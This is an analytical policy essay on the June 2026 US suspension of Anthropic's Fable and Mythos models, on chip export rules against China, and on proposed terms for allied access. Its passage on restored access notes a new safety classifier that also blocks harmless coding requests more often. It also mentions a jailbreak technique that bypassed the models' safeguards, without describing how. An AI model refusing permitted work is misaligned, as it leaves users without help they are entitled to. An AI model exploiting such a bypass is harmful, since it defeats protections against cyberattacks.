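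Commerce also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export of it. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review points to a 2016 rule in which the department said that technology is not released just because someone could potentially access it. Commerce's best reply may be that a rival can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. But software regulations are a poor precedent for this argument, because giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

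In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more willing to accept the government's authority, though he found the facts unclear. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

The process was also unusual. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. S&P Global (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. If Commerce's reading of the law is right, the department can withdraw any American AI service from any country in the same way.

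### How access came back

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Which customers could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both | The public for Fable, trusted partners for Mythos |
| 12 June | Lutnick required a licence | None |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempted a list of organisations | Those organisations, for Mythos only |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifted the controls on both models | No immediate change for Fable |
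| 1 July | Anthropic switched Fable back on | The public worldwide for Fable, a set of US organisations for Mythos |

The exemption of 26 June also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick credited the company with "significant progress" but reserved the right to change the list at any time.

Anthropic's main technical concession was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give government evaluators earlier access to new models and their safeguards. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

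These promises accompanied the return of access, but officials had not published a test that Anthropic had to pass. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, had asked for one on 18 June. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked, among other things, who could restore access, what evidence would be enough and whether other developers' models had the same capability.

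Anthropic's own tests suggest that the ban achieved little. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Kessler told Congress that the government makes its own assessments and pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the new safeguards and the ones in place when Lutnick acted, and found both extraordinarily strong.

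Neither finding rules out a more dangerous bypass. The 99 per cent figure applies to one technique, and Anthropic expects other techniques to appear.

### What allied governments asked for

The European Commission said within two days that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, then called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and said the episode showed why Europe had to depend less on foreign technology, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

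Downing Street lobbied the White House to exempt Britain from the controls, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). An exemption would have restored access without promising that it would last. Before Washington lifted the controls for everyone, no ally appears to have obtained a public guarantee of notice or continued service.

Access for some allies was slower to return. At the end of June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on letting more foreign partners use Mythos. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI to test, the first time it had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI did let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release.

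Minval Politika, an Azerbaijani outlet relaying the Financial Times, reports that some British officials suspected Washington of asking Anthropic to withhold the model. Nobody has confirmed this. The newspaper had also reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to new models. The legal restriction lasted 18 days, but afterwards an ally could not easily tell whether a refusal was the company's decision or the US government's, so it would not know whom to bargain with.

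### The chip limit that keeps moving

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to comply with earlier American limits. In April 2025 the US government told the company privately that it now needed a licence to sell the chip there, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on unsold stock and orders. The rules then loosened in stages, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying much of the newly available supply of chips.

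| Date | American change | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Already limiting exports of seven rare earths in response to US tariffs |
| July and August 2025 | Licences for the H20, with 15 per cent of the revenue going to the US government | Regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws, which it denied, and discouraged purchases |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Approval in principle for the stronger H200, then case-by-case licensing | Customs officers reportedly blocked the chip at first; officials later approved some purchases |
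| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad | The summit with Trump went ahead three days later |

China's reluctance to buy makes it harder to treat chip access as a concession. American officials could loosen the limit, but Beijing could still refuse to buy because it wanted customers for its own chipmakers or feared that Washington would change the rule again. Either motive would explain the reluctance, so it is unclear from China's conduct alone how much the American reversals contributed.

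The November rule targets the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. These chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries and, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, customers elsewhere that train models for such companies. If a data centre won't say who its customers are,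 the supplier has to assume that the rule applies.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to linked ones that share work. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites, 7,000 in all, without triggering it. Training one large model across those sites would be hard, but the company could still use the chips to answer customers' questions.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Exports to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). In the five new countries, companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report every month. A Malaysian cloud company therefore has to wait for a licence that an American competitor in the country doesn't need. This may well reduce smuggling, since Washington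 has more power over American companies, but it also gives those companies a commercial advantage in countries that had no say in the rule.

Sellers can't recall chips, and the rule partly makes up for this. A foreign data centre needs American permission to start serving a restricted company above the threshold, even with chips it already has. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence and may lose future supplies if they don't. The Vanguard USA adds that Commerce may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

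### Minerals and the truce

China can retaliate because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into motors, missiles and chip-making equipment. Its export controls of April 2025 hurt American manufacturers within weeks. When Washington agreed that July to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of a deal for rare-earth magnets.

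The same pattern recurred on a larger scale that autumn. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China announced controls on rare earths that covered even some products made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. The deal between Trump and Xi three weeks later paused both measures, China's until 10 November 2026. But China's commerce ministry kept the licensing system it had introduced in April, so it could still slow exports during the truce.

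The US government added new chip limits despite the truce. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Commerce issued the remote access rule on the day Trump left to meet Xi, and that he often takes or threatens such action before their meetings. Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Bessent, who runs Treasury, is also the main American negotiator in the trade talks with China, so the rule may also have served as leverage. But Commerce was under pressure over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, which could explain the timing just as well.

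The two governments have reportedly extended the truce to 10 January 2027, about four weeks after the G20 summit in Miami is due. The comment period on the chip rule is due to end on 19 January, and the 90 days for existing data centres would run out on about 17 February. If the truce lapsed, China could therefore restore its mineral controls before the chip rule took full effect for existing customers. American officials could also offer to soften the rule in return for a longer truce, since they are still taking comments on it.

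### Comparing the two limits

| | Model suspension of June 2026 | Chip rules of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None for users; disputed for Anthropic | None for the H20 in April 2025; three days before the November 2026 rule took effect, plus 90 days for existing data centres |
| Stated criteria | None for suspending or restoring access | Published numbers and countries in the 2026 rules |
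| Reversibility | Anthropic could restore service within a day of the controls ending | Washington can stop shipments quickly but can't retrieve chips |
| Effect on third countries | Allies and rivals lost access together | New licences for five countries and customer checks for data centres worldwide |
| Retaliation | No known trade measures; calls for European AI | Mineral controls during the wider trade dispute, and limits on buying American chips |

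The chip rule is more predictable than the model suspension because a company can read the threshold and count its chips. Commerce could publish a similar description of the models that concern it. Mayer Brown suggests using an existing category for newly controlled technologies, so that every developer would know the technical threshold.

But predictable rules aren't necessarily more acceptable to the countries they restrict. The November rule is much clearer than Lutnick's letter, yet a Chinese company that loses its rented chips has just as much reason to want its own.

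### The case for acting fast and alone

A government that believes criminals can bypass a model's safeguards and get its help breaking into power grids has good reasons to withdraw access immediately. Warning users first would give attackers time to use the bypass, and consulting a dozen allies could leak it. The officials who first hear of a bypass can't know whether it is minor, and people can do damage with a model that is in use around the world while officials find out.

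Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a bypass gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. If it does, each day of access will do 100 units of harm, while a shutdown does users 5 units of harm a day. The expected harm from leaving the model on is 10 units a day, so the government should suspend access. If two days of testing reduce the chance to 2 per cent, the expected harm falls to 2 units a day and it should restore access. These numbers are invented, but a government in this position could be right to suspend access within an hour and wrong to take two weeks to restore any of it.

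This argument is weaker for chips, because buyers usually need months to train a model with them. The government worries instead that buyers will stockpile chips during the notice period. A buyer that normally receives 10,000 chips a month would get at least 30,000 during 90 days' notice, and more if it rushed its orders. But officials could cap deliveries during that period at the recent monthly average.

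Kessler also defended the government's discretion, telling Congress that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. He said companies now know that his bureau has tools against those that don't follow the voluntary process for sharing models before release. Uncertainty may make developers more careful, but it is a poor way to keep allies, because they can't reduce their risk of a suspension by testing a model they didn't build.

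### Whether others will build their own

European researchers disagreed about what to do after the June suspension. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin, who wants Europe to develop and run its own capable models because American ones can disappear at any time. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doesn't think Europe can match Mythos or Fable. He would secure access through contracts linked to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

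Röttger's view seems more realistic for the next few years, since Europe lacks the large data centres and electricity it would need. The European Commission had already proposed a law to reduce dependence on foreign AI earlier in June, so the suspension strengthened an existing policy. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the suspension was probably a security measure, possibly a misguided one, and not a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. But whatever the motive for a suspension, a government that relies on the model to defend its networks loses access to it.

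Export controls on AI could fail the way controls on encryption did in the 1990s. Washington tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but equally good software became available everywhere and the controls mostly handicapped American companies. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) points out that AI differs from encryption because developers keep their best models on their own servers and running such a model takes far more hardware than encrypting a message. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) nevertheless argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. The controls could still slow the spread, and the delay would be more useful if Washington used it to agree on rules that outlast the American lead in AI.

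### Terms for an access agreement

An agreement between the United States and its allies could keep the power to suspend a model quickly while limiting how long a mistaken suspension lasts. The terms proposed below would need the developers' cooperation.

| Term | Possible wording | How it would have applied in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Suspend only for a bypass that gives attackers a serious capability that widely available tools lack | By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would not have qualified |
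| Notice | Thirty days with reasons; in an emergency, immediate suspension with a written explanation to allies within 24 hours | Allies would have learned the reason by Saturday evening |
| Continuity | Named hospitals, network defenders and safety institutes keep access with extra monitoring, or at least keep the previous model | Listed organisations, foreign ones included, would not have waited two weeks or longer |
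| Review | An emergency suspension ends after seven days unless officials renew it with test results and say what would restore access | The order would have lapsed on 19 June or come with a published test |

Governments could adapt their criteria from a scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easily others can find it. Developers shouldn't do the scoring alone, since a low score keeps their product on sale. CAISI and an allied institute could each test the jailbreak, but the allied institute would need access to the model before any crisis.

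The emergency exception is the hardest part to limit. If Washington could renew a suspension every week on secret evidence, the seven-day limit would mean little. The agreement could let Washington renew once without showing its evidence, but require it to show the evidence to an allied institute before renewing again. Washington would still decide, but another government would know whether there was a real danger.

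Letting hospitals keep access during a suspension creates a security risk, because an attacker could try to steal a hospital's account. Guaranteeing access to the previous model instead would be safer and easier to negotiate. Anthropic's older models stayed online throughout the June suspension, but nobody had promised allies that they would.

Developers would also need access controls as specific as the agreement's limits, so that a limit on foreigners doesn't cause another worldwide shutdown. A company can prepare to cut off one customer or country, or to disable one cybersecurity function, and test the controls before it needs them.

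None of this would bind Congress or a later president, who could still order a suspension under domestic law. Allies would have to rely on the US government's interest in keeping them as customers, and perhaps on the kind of trade threats Röttger suggests.

The United States would not offer China guaranteed access to a model like Mythos. But the two governments could promise 60 days' notice of new limits on chips and minerals, and keep shipments at their recent average until the notice period ends. Each could check that the other was keeping the promise by looking at published rules and its own companies' orders, without inspecting a data centre. An exception for smuggling would let the United States act at once against a named company, but not a whole country. China would need the same right against buyers that diverted minerals to weapons makers, and Washington might find that hard to accept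 because its own arms industry uses those minerals.
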